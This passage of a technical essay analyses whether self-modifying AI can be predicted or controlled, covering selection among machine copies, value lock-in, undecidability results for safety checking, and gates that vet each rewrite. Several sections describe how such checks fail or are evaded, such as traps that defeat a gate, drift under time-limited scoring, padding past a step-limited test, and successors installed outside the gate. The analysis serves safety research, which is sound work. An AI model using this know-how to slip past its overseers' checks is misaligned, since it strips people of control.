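The philosopher Ragnar van der Merwe criticises the view at more length in *Stuart Kauffman's Metaphysics of the Adjacent Possible*, reading Kauffman as making a claim about reality and not only about models. Kauffman uses "the adjacent possible" to mean the things that could come to exist given what exists now, and he treats these possibilities as real. Van der Merwe argues that fixed laws of nature can't determine which things are possible, because Kauffman holds that life evolves free of them. Human intuitions can't determine it either, because human minds are products of the same evolution and Kauffman says that nobody knows what can happen. Van der Merwe concludes that if nothing determines what is possible, flying spaghetti monsters are as possible as swim bladders.

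Software escapes this trilemma through the option that Kauffman rejects for life, because the rules of the programming language determine which successors are possible. Van der Merwe (2020) also objects, in an earlier review of one of Kauffman's books (*Book review of Stuart Kauffman*), that the theory relies mostly on "enablement" without a precise definition of the term.

### Selection among the copies

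Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen come at the question from another side. Even if engineers start with a complete and careful design, they argue, selection among its variants will govern what the system becomes. They have in mind AI that can maintain and reproduce all its own hardware without people. *The convergent dynamic we missed* condenses the argument into three steps:

1. The parts of such a system affect their surroundings in more ways than any built-in control mechanism can detect and correct.
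2. Some of those effects happen to help the parts that produced them to survive or multiply, and the system can't correct all of this feedback.
3. The surroundings therefore drift towards the conditions that the machinery needs, which are not the conditions that humans need.

Landry and Ellen call this substrate-needs convergence. They contrast it with instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals will seek some of the same means, such as money or energy. Instrumental convergence depends on what a system is trying to achieve. *The convergent dynamic we missed* attributes substrate-needs convergence to external selection, which acts on every component, including those that have no goals.

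Suppose that self-copying factories differ slightly, and that one in a million has a cooling system that happens to dry the surrounding air. Dry air slows rust, so these factories last longer and leave 1 per cent more copies per generation. Their ratio to ordinary factories grows by a factor of 1.01 per generation, so they become the majority after about 1,400 generations, when 1.01^t passes a million. Nobody designed the factories to dry out the planet, and none of them is trying to. This is natural selection, which doesn't require DNA. A summary of *the selfish machine*, a critical paper on a related argument about AI, accepts that natural selection can work in any material that meets a few minimal conditions.

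So the mechanism is real, but the three steps don't establish the impossibility result that Landry and Ellen want. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, an introduction to the theory, presents a self-sufficient machine ecosystem compatible with biological life as impossible in principle to build. But a control mechanism that misses most effects may still catch the important ones, as a thermostat controls room temperature without tracking individual air molecules. In the factory example, suppose that inspectors scrap 2 per cent of the dry factories in each generation. The ratio now changes by a factor of 1.01 × 0.98, or about 0.99, and the dry factories slowly disappear. Whether selection is stronger than control depends on the rates, and an impossibility proof would have to show that it is stronger for every possible design.

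Landry and Ellen can fairly reply that inspectors can scrap only what they recognise as a problem. The swim bladder example is relevant again here, because a side effect that nobody thought to look for can spread for a thousand generations before anyone measures it.

A factory system is open to weather, ore and sunlight, so its design alone never settled its future. A specification that also covered the surroundings would settle which variants spread, or at least give the odds, so selection is not an extra force that overrides the specification. Landry and Ellen's argument is a warning to engineers who specify the machine but not its surroundings.

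### Error correction and lock-in

Selection needs variation, and digital copying can make accidental variation extremely rare. "AGI and Lock-in", by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, builds on this fact to argue that advanced AI could keep an institution and its values stable for a very long time. According to Formation Research, a group that studies such lock-in, the argument is that a computer could store a complex set of values as data, correct errors and keep copies in many places. Human regimes have no comparable way to preserve their values. Formation Research gives the example of North Korea, where each new leader brought a different personality and different abilities despite great efforts at continuity. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action could interrupt a well-built digital institution.

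The arithmetic behind this is simple. Suppose a system copies a file containing its goals, and one copy in a million comes out wrong. Over a billion copies it should expect

10^9 × 10^−6 = 1,000 errors.

Now suppose that at each step the system makes three copies independently, compares them and keeps whatever at least two of them agree on. A wrong version can win only if two or more copies are wrong. There are three ways to choose the two bad copies, and each pair goes wrong with probability (10^−6)². The chance of failure at one step is therefore about 3 × 10^−12, and over a billion steps the expected number of failures is

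10^9 × 3 × 10^−12 = 0.003.

That is roughly a 1 in 300 chance of any failure. It's an overestimate, because two bad copies will usually be bad in different ways, and then no wrong version gets a majority. Five copies would lower the figure to about 10^−8, since three would have to go wrong together.

The system has to keep checking. If it lets the three lines of copies run for 1,000 steps between votes, each line has about one chance in 1,000 of having gone wrong by the next vote. The chance that two have gone wrong is about three in a million. There are a million such votes in a billion steps, so the expected number of failures rises from 0.003 to 3.

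The assumption that errors occur independently matters even more. Suppose one error in every thousand has a common cause, such as a bug in the copying software, that damages all three copies in the same way. Such an error happens once in 10^9 steps, and the vote can't catch it because all the copies agree. The expected number of failures over a billion steps is then about 1, over 300 times the figure for independent errors. Adding more copies with the same bug doesn't help. The remedy is to make the copies differ in hardware, software and location, but this may not protect against common causes the designers haven't thought of.

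The vote also protects only what is in the file. A sentence about human welfare can be preserved exactly and still change meaning if the part of the system that interprets it changes. Engineers could preserve the interpreter too, or even the whole program, but a system that preserves its whole program no longer modifies itself. Today's neural networks may have no separate file of goals to protect, because whatever goals a network has are spread through the same numbers that change when it learns. The vote would not stop Landry and Ellen's factories from drying the air either, because the drying is a side effect of the blueprint, not a copying error, and would happen even if every factory matched its blueprint exactly.

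Error correction does not protect against a change that the system makes on purpose. If the system decides to adopt new goals, it writes them into all three copies, so the next vote is unanimous and the new goals are copied as reliably as the old ones were. Some models of rational agents imply that a system would usually choose to keep its goals, but that is a claim about its motives, and the reliability of its memory is not evidence for it.

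The same reliability is a danger if the preserved goals are bad. Formation Research accepts the stability argument, so it looks for ways to break a lock-in, such as adding random noise to a neural network's weights while it runs. The noise would probably weaken the system's other abilities too. Formation Research also proposes building in regular restarts that return the system to an earlier configuration, but acknowledges that this fails if the system can modify its own architecture.

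## Proofs that no general method predicts every self-modifying program

The philosophical arguments about counterpredictive boxes and swim bladders do not rule out that an outside observer could predict any closed program, given its specification and enough time. Computability theory shows that although the observer can find out what the program will be doing at any given step, no single method can determine, for every program, whether it will *ever* do a certain thing.

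### The halting problem

Suppose someone has written a program H that takes the text of any program p and any input x, always finishes, and correctly reports whether p would halt on x. A programmer could then use H as a part of another program, q, which works like this:

1. Take the text of a program p as input.
2. Use H to find out whether p halts when its input is p's own text.
3. If the answer is yes, loop forever. If the answer is no, stop.

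Running q on its own text leads to a contradiction. If q halts, then H returned yes and q went into an endless loop, so q doesn't halt. If q doesn't halt, then H returned no and q stopped at once. The only assumption was that H exists, so H cannot exist.

The argument applies to any program H, whether H searches for proofs, analyses the structure of the code or runs a neural network.

Hamkins and Nenu (2024) point out in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* that this proof, usually credited to Turing, isn't in his 1936 paper. His machines were supposed to run forever, and the word "halt" never appears. Stephen Kleene published the familiar argument in 1952, and Martin Davis gave the problem its name in 1958. Turing did prove that no procedure can decide whether a program will ever print a given symbol. That is almost the same problem, because printing the symbol can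 serve as the signal to stop. It is also closer to what people want to know about a self-modifying system, which is whether it will ever do a particular thing.

### A harmless system with a machine running inside it

Let M be any program together with its input. From the text of M, anyone can build the following self-modifying system:

1. The first version does a harmless job, such as sorting files. It also stores the text of M and M's starting state.
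2. Before each rewrite, the current version runs M for one more step.
3. If M hasn't halted, the successor is the same program with M's new state stored in it.
4. If M has halted, the successor is a program that deletes all the files.

This system stays harmless forever exactly when M never halts. Building it is mechanical and doesn't require knowing whether M halts. If a program could correctly predict whether any given self-modifying system ever becomes harmful, applying it to this system would determine whether M halts. This would work for every M, but no program can solve the halting problem for every M.

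Every version of the system completes its task and promptly produces a successor, so the difficulty doesn't come from versions getting stuck. Keeping a forecast secret is enough to stop a counterpredictive box from making it false, but secrecy makes no difference here because the system never reads a forecast.

Some choices of M turn the prediction into an unsolved mathematical problem. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program that checks each even number from 4 upward and performs a forbidden operation if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true. Nobody has proved the conjecture, and there is no counterexample below 4 × 10^18. So nobody can currently certify the program, even though it is short and has no hidden parts.

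Pérez-Acle adds that the Collatz conjecture would give another such program, but the same construction fails there. A search can establish that an even number isn't the sum of two primes, because there are only finitely many pairs to try. If some starting number grew forever under the Collatz rule, a program that followed the rule would keep running without ever establishing this, so it could stay harmless even though the conjecture was false.

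### Rice's theorem

Harm is only one example of a property that no procedure can decide for every program. H. G. Rice proved in 1953 that the same is true of any property that depends only on the function a program computes, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it.

The proof is another reduction. Suppose that programs that never produce output lack a property P, and that some program q has it. For any program M, we can write a new program that first runs M silently and then, if M halts, treats its own input exactly as q would. The new program has P if M halts, because it computes the same function as q, and lacks P if M doesn't halt, because it never produces output. A procedure that decides P would therefore decide whether M halts. If programs that never produce output have P, the same argument works with a q that lacks it.

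*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) lists some innocent-looking questions that Rice's theorem covers, such as whether a program accepts only a single input, as a password checker should. The paper states the theorem for "any non-trivial property" of a Turing machine, which is too broad, because the theorem covers only properties of what the machine computes, not properties of its description.

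Rice's theorem doesn't directly cover a system that causes harm before producing an answer, or never produces one. Pérez-Acle extends the idea to rules about visible actions, such as performing a forbidden operation or publishing a value. Any such rule must either permit or forbid a program that never does anything visible. If the rule permits some programs and forbids others, no procedure can accept every program in the same group as the inactive one without also accepting some from the other group, because a program that has done nothing visible so far may still act later.

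### What waiting can settle

A weaker requirement than always answering is that a procedure answer whenever the answer is yes, even if it might otherwise run forever. Simulation meets this requirement for the claim "this system eventually does harm".

No such procedure exists for "this system never does harm". If one did, an observer could alternate between running one step of it and one step of the simulation. Eventually, either the procedure would confirm that the system never does harm or the simulation would reach a harmful action. That would decide the question for every system, which is impossible.

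Watching a program is a bad way to establish that it is permanently safe, and Pérez-Acle shows that looking for a proof, or for any other evidence that a machine can check in finite time, doesn't solve the problem. If every safe program had such evidence and no unsafe program did, a search through all possible evidence would eventually confirm exactly the safe programs, which no general method can do. Any trustworthy system of evidence will therefore leave out some safe programs.

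If a closed system returns to an exact earlier state, memory included, it will repeat itself forever, as the Collatz program does once it reaches 4, 2 and 1. If it has done no harm by then, watching it has confirmed that it is permanently safe. Hamkins and Nenu note that the hard cases are programs that run forever without repeating.

Some requirements are worse, because no procedure can reliably confirm either compliance or violation. Pérez-Acle gives the example of a program that must eventually answer every request. Number the requests 0, 1, 2 and so on, and consider two programs:

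- The step counter handles request n by running M for n steps. If M has halted by then it loops forever, and otherwise it answers. It answers every request exactly when M never halts.
- The waiter handles every request by running M to the end and then answering. It fails to answer exactly when M never halts.

A procedure that confirmed compliance could show that M never halts when applied to the step counter, and so could a procedure that confirmed violations when applied to the waiter. Neither procedure can exist, because running M already confirms halting if M halts, so combining that run with either procedure would solve the halting problem.

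### Safe from some point on

Engineers might accept early mistakes from a system that learns, as long as the mistakes eventually stop. But predicting whether a system will be harmless from some point on is even harder than predicting whether it will always be harmless.

Mathematicians compare how hard impossible problems are by imagining a halting oracle, a device that correctly determines whether any ordinary program halts. No program can do this. With an oracle, an observer could easily check whether a system is permanently safe. The observer would write a program that runs the system and halts at the first harm, then use the oracle to determine whether that program halts. The same method would show whether any harm occurs after step 1,000, or after any other step the observer names.

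But "harmless from some point on" doesn't specify a step. The observer can ask whether any harm comes after step 1, then after step 2, and so on, and will eventually be told no if the harm stops, but will keep asking forever if it doesn't.

That rules out only one way of using the oracle. Hamkins and Nenu explain that asking whether a program does something infinitely often is strictly harder than asking whether it halts, so every way of using the oracle must fail. A direct proof starts with programs that can consult the oracle as they run. The argument about H and q applies to them unchanged, so no program with an oracle can decide which programs with an oracle halt. Let N be one of these programs, and build an ordinary self-modifying system, with no oracle, that keeps guessing what N does:

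1. In round s, the system runs N from the beginning for up to s steps. Whenever N consults the oracle about some program, the system runs that program for s steps. It supplies the answer "halts" if the program has halted by then, and "doesn't halt" if not.
2. If N halts in this simulation, with the same questions and answers as in the previous round, the system does nothing harmful.
3. Otherwise, the system does one harmful thing. Then it rewrites itself for round s + 1.

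If N really halts, it consults the oracle only finitely many times, so from some round on all the guesses are correct and the harm stops.

Conversely, suppose the harm stops. From then on, N halts in every round with the same questions and answers. A "halts" answer is always correct, because the system has seen the program halt. A "doesn't halt" answer that remains in every later round must be correct too. The simulation therefore matches what N does with the real oracle, so N halts.

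The system is therefore harmless from some point on if and only if N halts, and no predictor, even one with a halting oracle, can decide for every N whether it halts.

| Claim about a closed system | Some procedure confirms it whenever it is true | Some procedure refutes it whenever it is false | A halting oracle settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It does X at least once | Yes | No | Yes |
| It never does X | No | Yes | Yes |
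| It does X infinitely often | No | No | No |
| It never does X after some point | No | No | No |

The Collatz conjecture fits the third row. A program can apply the Collatz rule repeatedly, starting from 1, then from 2, then from 3, and so on, moving to the next starting number whenever it reaches 1. The conjecture is true exactly when this program moves on infinitely often.

### Viruses and superintelligence

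Fred Cohen applied the self-referential argument to real self-modifying programs, giving the proof in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) and again in a journal article, *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987). He defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by modifying them to include "a possibly evolved copy of itself". By this definition, even a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine code) is a virus if it compiles a new version of itself.

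Suppose a detector D can correctly tell whether any program is a virus. Cohen described a program that runs D on its own text and infects other files only if D's output is "not a virus". If D's output is "not a virus", the program infects other files, so it is a virus. If D's output is "virus", the program never infects anything, so it is not a virus. D is wrong in both cases, so no such detector can exist.

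The recursion theorem guarantees that a program can use its own text, as this construction requires. Rice's theorem only rules out a perfect detector, whereas this construction produces a specific program that defeats a given detector D. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) also stresses this difference. Keeping D secret would make that program harder for attackers to write, but it wouldn't make D correct, because the program exists whether or not anyone knows enough to write it.

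A virus can also change its own text each time it copies itself, and Cohen showed that it is also undecidable whether two versions do the same thing. Suppose both versions run an equivalence tester on the pair and then behave so that its answer is wrong. If the tester returns "equivalent", one version prints 1 and the other prints 0. If it returns "different", neither prints anything, so they behave identically.

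These proofs do not stop defenders from detecting a particular virus. Cohen's simplest example put the number 1234567 on the first line of every file it infected, and a program of a few lines could refuse to run such files. An attacker who knew about the check could change the line to 123456. In *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, Evans (2017) writes that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless", and advises defenders to aim for methods that work well in practice.

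Alfonseca and colleagues used a reduction from the halting problem to argue that nobody can contain a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any human. Their program runs a Turing machine T on an input I and then runs a procedure for harming humans. It does harm exactly when T halts, so no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will do harm. Their program works like the harmless system with M inside it, except that it does not rewrite itself.

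The title of their paper is stronger than the result. They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. A sealed box wouldn't count, because it would also block harmless actions. So the theorem rules out a filter that blocks every harmful program and no harmless ones, but not one that also blocks some harmless ones.

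The theorem also leaves open whether an actual superintelligence would be predictable, because a system that can run any program may still be easy to predict in the respect that matters. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent program must be able to simulate any Turing machine, and infer that it is as hard to predict as the whole set of Turing machines. But suppose a language has an instruction for deleting files, and someone uses the language to write an interpreter that skips this instruction. The interpreter can still carry out any computation, and a short proof shows that it never deletes a file.

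Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, survey dozens of theorems of this type and warn that some rest on hidden assumptions that limit their use. They class the results on halting, Rice's theorem and containment as limits on deduction, and conclude that such limits "deny 100%-guarantees for security". This is true if the checker must accept every safe program, but a checker that may reject some safe programs can give a full guarantee for the ones it accepts.

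### Does safety survive the next rewrite?

The harmless system with M inside it may take any number of rewrites to turn harmful. Gumbau Mezquita instead considers a single rewrite and asks whether the successor has a property P if and only if the present version does. He assumes that the rewriting operation F gives every program a successor, and that programs that compute the same function have successors that compute the same function as each other. He also assumes that F is disruptive, meaning that a program that never produces any output lacks P, as does its successor, while some program q has P but its successor lacks it.

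Under these conditions, no procedure can decide for every program whether its status stays the same, meaning that the program and its successor either both have P or both lack it. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same status. The assumptions about F make this property semantic, and it is non-trivial because the silent program has it and q lacks it.

The theorem is correct, but it doesn't quite answer the question of an engineer who has already checked the present version and wants to know whether its successor will be safe too. Gumbau Mezquita claims as a corollary that no algorithm can answer this question, even when the present version is known to have P. The corollary doesn't follow from the theorem, because the difficulty might lie entirely in finding out whether the present version has P.

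This is the case in his own example, where P is the property of being total, which means giving an answer for every input. The successor gives the same answer as the present version for input 0 and runs forever on every other input. This rule meets all his conditions. But no successor is total, so if the engineer knows that the present version is total, a procedure that just prints "no" is always right.

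He is also wrong to conclude that lasting certification is available only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, and therefore only for narrow AI. Let P be "answers every input with an even number". Let each successor add 2 to all of its predecessor's answers, except that if the predecessor answers 0 to input 0, the successor answers 1 to every input. This rule is disruptive, since the program that always answers 0 has P and its successor doesn't. Now start with a program that always answers 2. Its first successor always answers 4, the next always answers 6, and so on. The behaviour never stops changing, yet a one-line proof shows that every version has P.

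The corollary needs a present version that is harmless whether or not M halts, and a successor that is harmful only if M halts. Let P be "answers every input, and never with the word HARM". Then use this rewriting rule:

1. The present version answers every input with the text of M. It has P whatever M does.
2. The successor obtains the text of M by running the present version's code on input 0.
3. On input n, the successor runs M for n steps. It answers HARM if M has halted by then, and OK if not.

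The successor has P exactly when M never halts. So for this F, no procedure can decide in every case whether the successor is safe, even though the present version is known to be safe. Writing the successor takes only a moment, but what it would do across infinitely many inputs is undecidable.

This repaired result is weaker than the original claim because it holds for some rewriting rules, not for every rule that meets Gumbau Mezquita's conditions. An engineer who can restrict F may be able to avoid it. Without such a restriction, even a perfect certificate for the present version may not help judge the next one.

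### Easy programs, and programs built to be easy

All these theorems concern methods that must work for every program, and they assume unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A particular program may be easy to predict, and short random ones usually are. Pérez-Acle ran all 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions in a small language, and every program that performed the forbidden operation first did so by its sixth step.

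Pérez-Acle also tested 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which about 1.6 per cent were unsafe. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, an 8-step test missed 30.2 per cent, a 16-step test 2.9 per cent and a 32-step test 0.2 per cent. Tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe program of any length.

These figures probably overstate slightly how well testing works, because they leave out the programs whose behaviour Pérez-Acle could not settle, which would include any very late violations. Real software also isn't a random string of instructions, and a programmer who wants to get past a 128-step test only has to add a longer delay.

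Another response is to build AI systems from parts already proved safe, rather than try to check arbitrary programs. Melo, Máximo and colleagues propose this in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) and its journal version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). Engineers would combine the parts only through operations that provably preserve safety. They could build an unlimited number of systems this way, all of them safe.

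A self-modifying system could build its successors under the same restriction. Safety would then be an invariant, a property that holds at the start and that every permitted rewrite preserves. The restriction would also rule out some safe systems, such as the harmless system with M inside it when M never halts but no one can prove that it doesn't.

Melo and colleagues also want every system to be guaranteed to halt. An ordinary feed-forward neural network already halts on every input, because it carries out a fixed number of operations each time. If the input has a fixed length of L bits, a checker could in principle try all 2^L possible inputs. But an input of just 300 bits, or about 38 characters of plain text, has roughly 2 × 10^90 possible values, which is far too many to try in practice.

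They therefore suggest a filter, a separate program called the judge, which inspects each output as it appears and replaces anything unacceptable with a harmless standard reply. This works for any model that halts, provided someone can write a correct judge, which they acknowledge is the main difficulty.

The guarantee weakens when engineers run the model in a loop to make an AI agent. The loop may never end, and a judge's approval of each output doesn't cover their combined effect. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the system into a final state after a fixed number of steps.

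Melo and colleagues claim that a guarantee of halting makes the system's other properties decidable as well. That is true only if the inputs are also limited. The successors that run M for n steps and then answer HARM or OK halt on every input, yet no procedure can decide which of them are safe. Melo and colleagues do say that halting would only make alignment checkable, not make a system aligned.

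The counter limits how many steps a self-modifying system can run, so an observer can in principle simulate all of them. Building from proven parts doesn't need this limit, because an invariant holds for every version of the system.

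## Proofs about checking each rewrite before it happens

A designer who can't predict where a self-modifying system will end up might still try to control it one step at a time, using a gate that accepts or rejects each proposed rewrite before it takes effect. Accepting only safe steps doesn't guarantee that the whole trace is safe. Whether it is depends on what the gate checks and on whether a later rewrite can change the gate.

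A gate is sound if it never accepts a bad rewrite, and complete if it never rejects a good one. Either property is easy to get alone, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

### A rewrite that is good only if the gate rejects it

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser and colleagues prove that no automatic gate is both sound and complete. They measure quality in about the simplest way possible. A program scores 1 if, on the input 0, it stops and outputs 1. Otherwise it scores 0. A rewrite is an improvement if the successor scores higher than the present version. The gate, V, must always finish with a verdict. The proof goes like this:

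1. Let the present version p be a program that outputs 0, so its score is 0.
2. Let the candidate q be a program that runs V on the proposal to replace p with q. If V accepts, q outputs 0. If V rejects, q outputs 1.
3. If V accepts q, then q scores 0 and is no improvement, so V isn't sound.
4. If V rejects q, then q scores 1 and is an improvement, so V isn't complete.

In step 2, q has to use its own full text. It can't simply store a complete copy of itself next to its other instructions, because the copy would have to be as long as the whole program. The recursion theorem provides another way. In Kleene's form, it says that for any procedure f that turns program texts into program texts, there is a program e that does exactly what f(e) does. Here f(e) is the program that outputs 0 if V accepts e as a replacement for p, and 1 if V rejects it. The construction of e is short:

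1. For any text x, let d(x) be the program "run x on its own text, treat the output as a program, and run that program". Writing down d(x) is mechanical, even if running it would never finish.
2. Let v be a program that takes a text x and outputs f(d(x)).
3. Let e be d(v).
4. By the definition of d, e runs v on v's own text. The output is f(d(v)), which is f(e), and e then runs it.

So e behaves as f(e) does, and e is the candidate q. It contains v but no complete copy of itself, and it computes its own text when needed.

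The same argument works if the crude score is replaced by any score that depends only on what a program does, provided that some program scores higher than another. The candidate then behaves like the worse program if the gate accepts it and like the better one if the gate rejects it. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the impossibility result on its own is close to Rice's theorem.

A designer loses very little if the gate rejects q. That program only runs V and outputs 1, so a plain program that outputs 1 would be just as good, and the gate can easily accept it. Completeness requires the gate to classify every text correctly, including needlessly convoluted ones, but a designer may only need the system to find *some* improvement.

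*The Self-Improvement Problem* shows that even this fails if the improvement has to come from a list that someone else supplies. Suppose a search program must pick an improvement on a program p from the list whenever there is one. The list contains one trap, followed by endless copies of p. The trap outputs 0 if the search program picks it, and 1 otherwise. If the search program picks the trap, the trap is no better than p. If it doesn't, the trap is an improvement, so the search program must return one, but everything else on the list is a copy of p. Reading the code that generates the list doesn't help. The proof relies on the rule that the search program can't write its own candidate.

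Adding randomness to the gate doesn't help either. Suppose a randomized gate always halts and judges each proposal correctly with probability at least 2/3. It has only finitely many possible runs on any one proposal, so a deterministic program could simulate them all, add up the probability of acceptance, and accept if the total is at least one half. That program would be a sound and complete deterministic gate, which is impossible. A gate with memory fails too, because the theorem applies separately to each possible state of its memory.

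The theorem covers only computable procedures, so it doesn't apply to a gate where a person decides whether to allow a rewrite. That doesn't mean people judge rewrites well, since a proposer that can predict a reviewer's verdict can build the same kind of trap.

### Time limits and drift

The trap runs the gate inside itself, and a time limit prevents this. Suppose a program now scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within T steps, and the search program considers at most B proposals, each of which takes a limited time to generate. The search program can simulate each candidate for T steps and return the first one that beats the present version. It always finishes, and it makes no mistakes as measured by the time-limited score. A candidate that ran this search inside itself would use up its T steps before it could answer, so it would score 0.

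Moser and colleagues extend this to systems that interact with an environment, if the environment's probabilities are known and the number of steps is fixed. The guarantee can require a lot of computation. With ten possible observations at each of 20 steps, the search program may have to work through 10^20 histories for a single candidate.

A larger problem is that the time-limited score can rise at every rewrite while the true score falls. Suppose a program has six tasks. The true score is the number it eventually gets right, and the gate's time-limited score is the number it gets right within the limit. The first version gets all six right, but always just after the limit. Each rewrite makes the program fast enough to meet the limit on one more task, but wrong on another.

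| Version | Right and fast | Right but slow | Wrong | Score at the gate | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After rewrite 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After rewrite 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After rewrite 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The gate applies its measure correctly and accepts all three rewrites, but the system ends up half as good as it was. This happens even though nobody tried to trick the gate and no program refers to itself. Moser and colleagues recommend testing again from time to time with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss.

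This drift can't go on for long. Any task that a program completes in time also counts towards its true score, so the true score can never be below the score at the gate. A fourth accepted rewrite would need a score of at least 4 at the gate, which would bring the true score back up to at least 4. This limit holds only because a program can't pass a test without doing the task. If it could, the gate's score could keep rising while the true score fell to zero.

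### Rewrites that carry proofs

A gate can do better if it checks a property that every version must have, instead of a score that must keep rising. Suppose the following are all true:

1. The first version has a property I.
2. The gate accepts a successor only if it comes with a proof that the successor has I whenever the present version does, and the gate's proof checker is sound.
3. Having I includes installing no successor except through this gate.

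The first version has property I, and any version that has I can install only a successor that also has it. By induction, every version has I, however long the system runs, so I is an invariant. The proof takes a few lines and covers infinitely many rewrites, even though nobody knows what they will be.

Without the third condition, the argument holds for only one step. Suppose the gate requires only a proof that the successor never opens a network connection. It could correctly accept a successor that opens no connections but installs its own successor without any check, and that later version could do anything, including open network connections.

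Finding a suitable invariant can take some ingenuity. Consider again the program that starts with 2 and adds 2 at every rewrite. We can prove that it never holds 7 by using the invariant "holds an even number", which every rewrite preserves. "Doesn't hold 7" would not work as an invariant for a gate to check at each step, because a program holding 5 has this property and its successor doesn't. In general, the invariant has to be strong enough to imply the property people care about while still allowing useful rewrites.

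Engineers already rely on this kind of argument. *Keel* (2026) describes a proof checker that runs inside an operating system's kernel (its most privileged part) and checks proofs attached to small programs. Its invariant is that everything the checker has derived so far follows logically from the starting formula. The correctness proof shows that each rule preserves this invariant, so by induction it holds after any number of steps. Developers can add new algebraic rules without redoing the proof for the whole checker, because the rules are stored in a table and each one needs only its own proof.

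### The Gödel machine

The best-known design for self-modification by proof is the Gödel machine. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that looks for rewrites, as soon as it proves that the rewrite is useful.

The starting software has a part that acts in the world and a part that searches for proofs. The proofs start from axioms that describe the hardware, the starting program, the costs of its actions and whatever its designers know about the environment. A further axiom gives the utility function, a formula for how well the machine is doing, such as the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. The machine then works like this:

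1. The searcher runs many small programs that write proofs. Each can extend a proof only by citing an axiom, applying a rule of inference or recording what is in the machine's memory, so an invalid step can't get in.
2. The small program also writes a candidate called the switchprog, which would carry out the rewrite.
3. A special instruction checks whether the last line of the proof is a target theorem. This states that running the switchprog at a certain time t1 gives higher utility than carrying on with the search.
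4. If it is, and there is still time before t1, the machine waits for t1 and then runs the switchprog.

The target theorem includes a time because searching and checking take time, and a rewrite that would have been worthwhile an hour ago may no longer be.

According to Schmidhuber, the utility of the first rewrite includes everything that follows from it, so its proof must already take all later rewrites into account. This is his answer to the worry that a useful first rewrite could allow a disastrous second one. The machine therefore has no rule that the gate must survive. It can delete its proof searcher, for instance in a dull environment where repeating one action forever brings the most reward. It can also replace its utility function, but only if it proves that the replacement is better according to the present one.

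This design is looser than an invariant with a permanent checker, and it requires harder proofs. If the successor will also act on proofs, the machine has to reason about whether those proofs are reliable, and a proof system is limited in what it can prove about its own reliability.

Schmidhuber proves that each rewrite is "globally optimal" by comparing it with continuing the search, which would include finding any better rewrite later. The term therefore means that rewriting now is better than waiting, and a mediocre rewrite can pass if a much better one would take too long to find.

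He also assumes only that the axioms are consistent, which isn't enough. Suppose a program runs forever, but the axioms include the false statement that it stops and still remain consistent. The machine could then prove that switching to a successor that waits for this program's output is worthwhile, and it would wait forever. The theorem needs the axioms to be sound, at least in what they imply about utility.

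Nobody has built a complete Gödel machine, and the time its proof search would take is a good reason. The initial searcher divides its time among proof-writing programs according to their probability under a simple starting distribution, so it is slower than the best such program by a constant factor of about one over that program's probability. If there are two possible instructions and the program needs 100 of them, the factor is 2^100, or about 10^30. Schmidhuber hopes that early rewrites will speed up the searcher, and some of those may be easy to justify. For example, proving that doubling a subroutine's speed is worth the small delay doesn't require calculating the utility of either choice.

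### Improvements that a proof gate must miss

Even with unlimited time, a sound gate that relies on proofs will miss infinitely many real improvements. Moser and colleagues use the same reasoning as Pérez-Acle. A program could list everything the gate ever accepts by searching through all possible proofs, but no program can list exactly the true improvements. If the gate missed only finitely many, adding those to the program's list would complete it, which is impossible.

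The proof uses the score from the main theorem. In its example, the present version runs some program M and then outputs 1, while the successor outputs 1 at once. The successor is an improvement exactly when M never halts, and no sound proof system can prove this for every M that never halts.

This doesn't seem a serious loss, because the successor is obviously no worse than the present version. Schmidhuber also describes a gate that accepts a rewrite if the rewrite provably does no harm. With this score, that gate would accept every real improvement, because running the successor is enough to prove that it outputs 1. The only harmless rewrites it would miss are some that replace one program scoring 0 with another.

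The limit does matter for more ambitious scores. Suppose a program scores 2 if it answers every possible request safely, 0 if it ever gives a harmful answer, and 1 otherwise. The present version refuses every request, so it scores 1. As in the repaired version of Gumbau Mezquita's corollary, the successor handles request n by running M for n steps, then gives a safe answer if M hasn't halted and a harmful one if it has. The successor scores 2 if M never halts and 0 if it halts, so this time, under either rule, the gate needs a proof that M never halts. Letting the machine change its axioms doesn't remove this limit, because the machine with all its later axioms is still one program, and that program can't accept all the improvements without also accepting some mistakes.

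Schmidhuber replies that a real machine deals with a limited number of events in a limited life, and that humans can't profit from unprovable improvements either. The first point is fair, since a long enough calculation would answer questions about a limited life. But the machine has to find its proof while the rewrite is still useful, so it will also miss improvements that are provable but too hard to prove in time.

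### Reflective programs with a gate

Proof-carrying rewrites also exist in working software. A reflective programming language lets a program inspect and change the rules it runs by. Researchers largely gave up on the idea because programs that could change the meaning of the language were almost impossible to reason about, as Amin (2026) recounts in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*. Mitchell Wand showed in 1998 that, in one such setting, one program can safely replace another only if the two are identical except for their variable names.

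Amin proposes allowing any change to the rules that comes with a proof that the proof checker Lean accepts. A person, a language model or a search program can propose the change. The proposer doesn't have to be trustworthy, because acceptance depends only on the proof.

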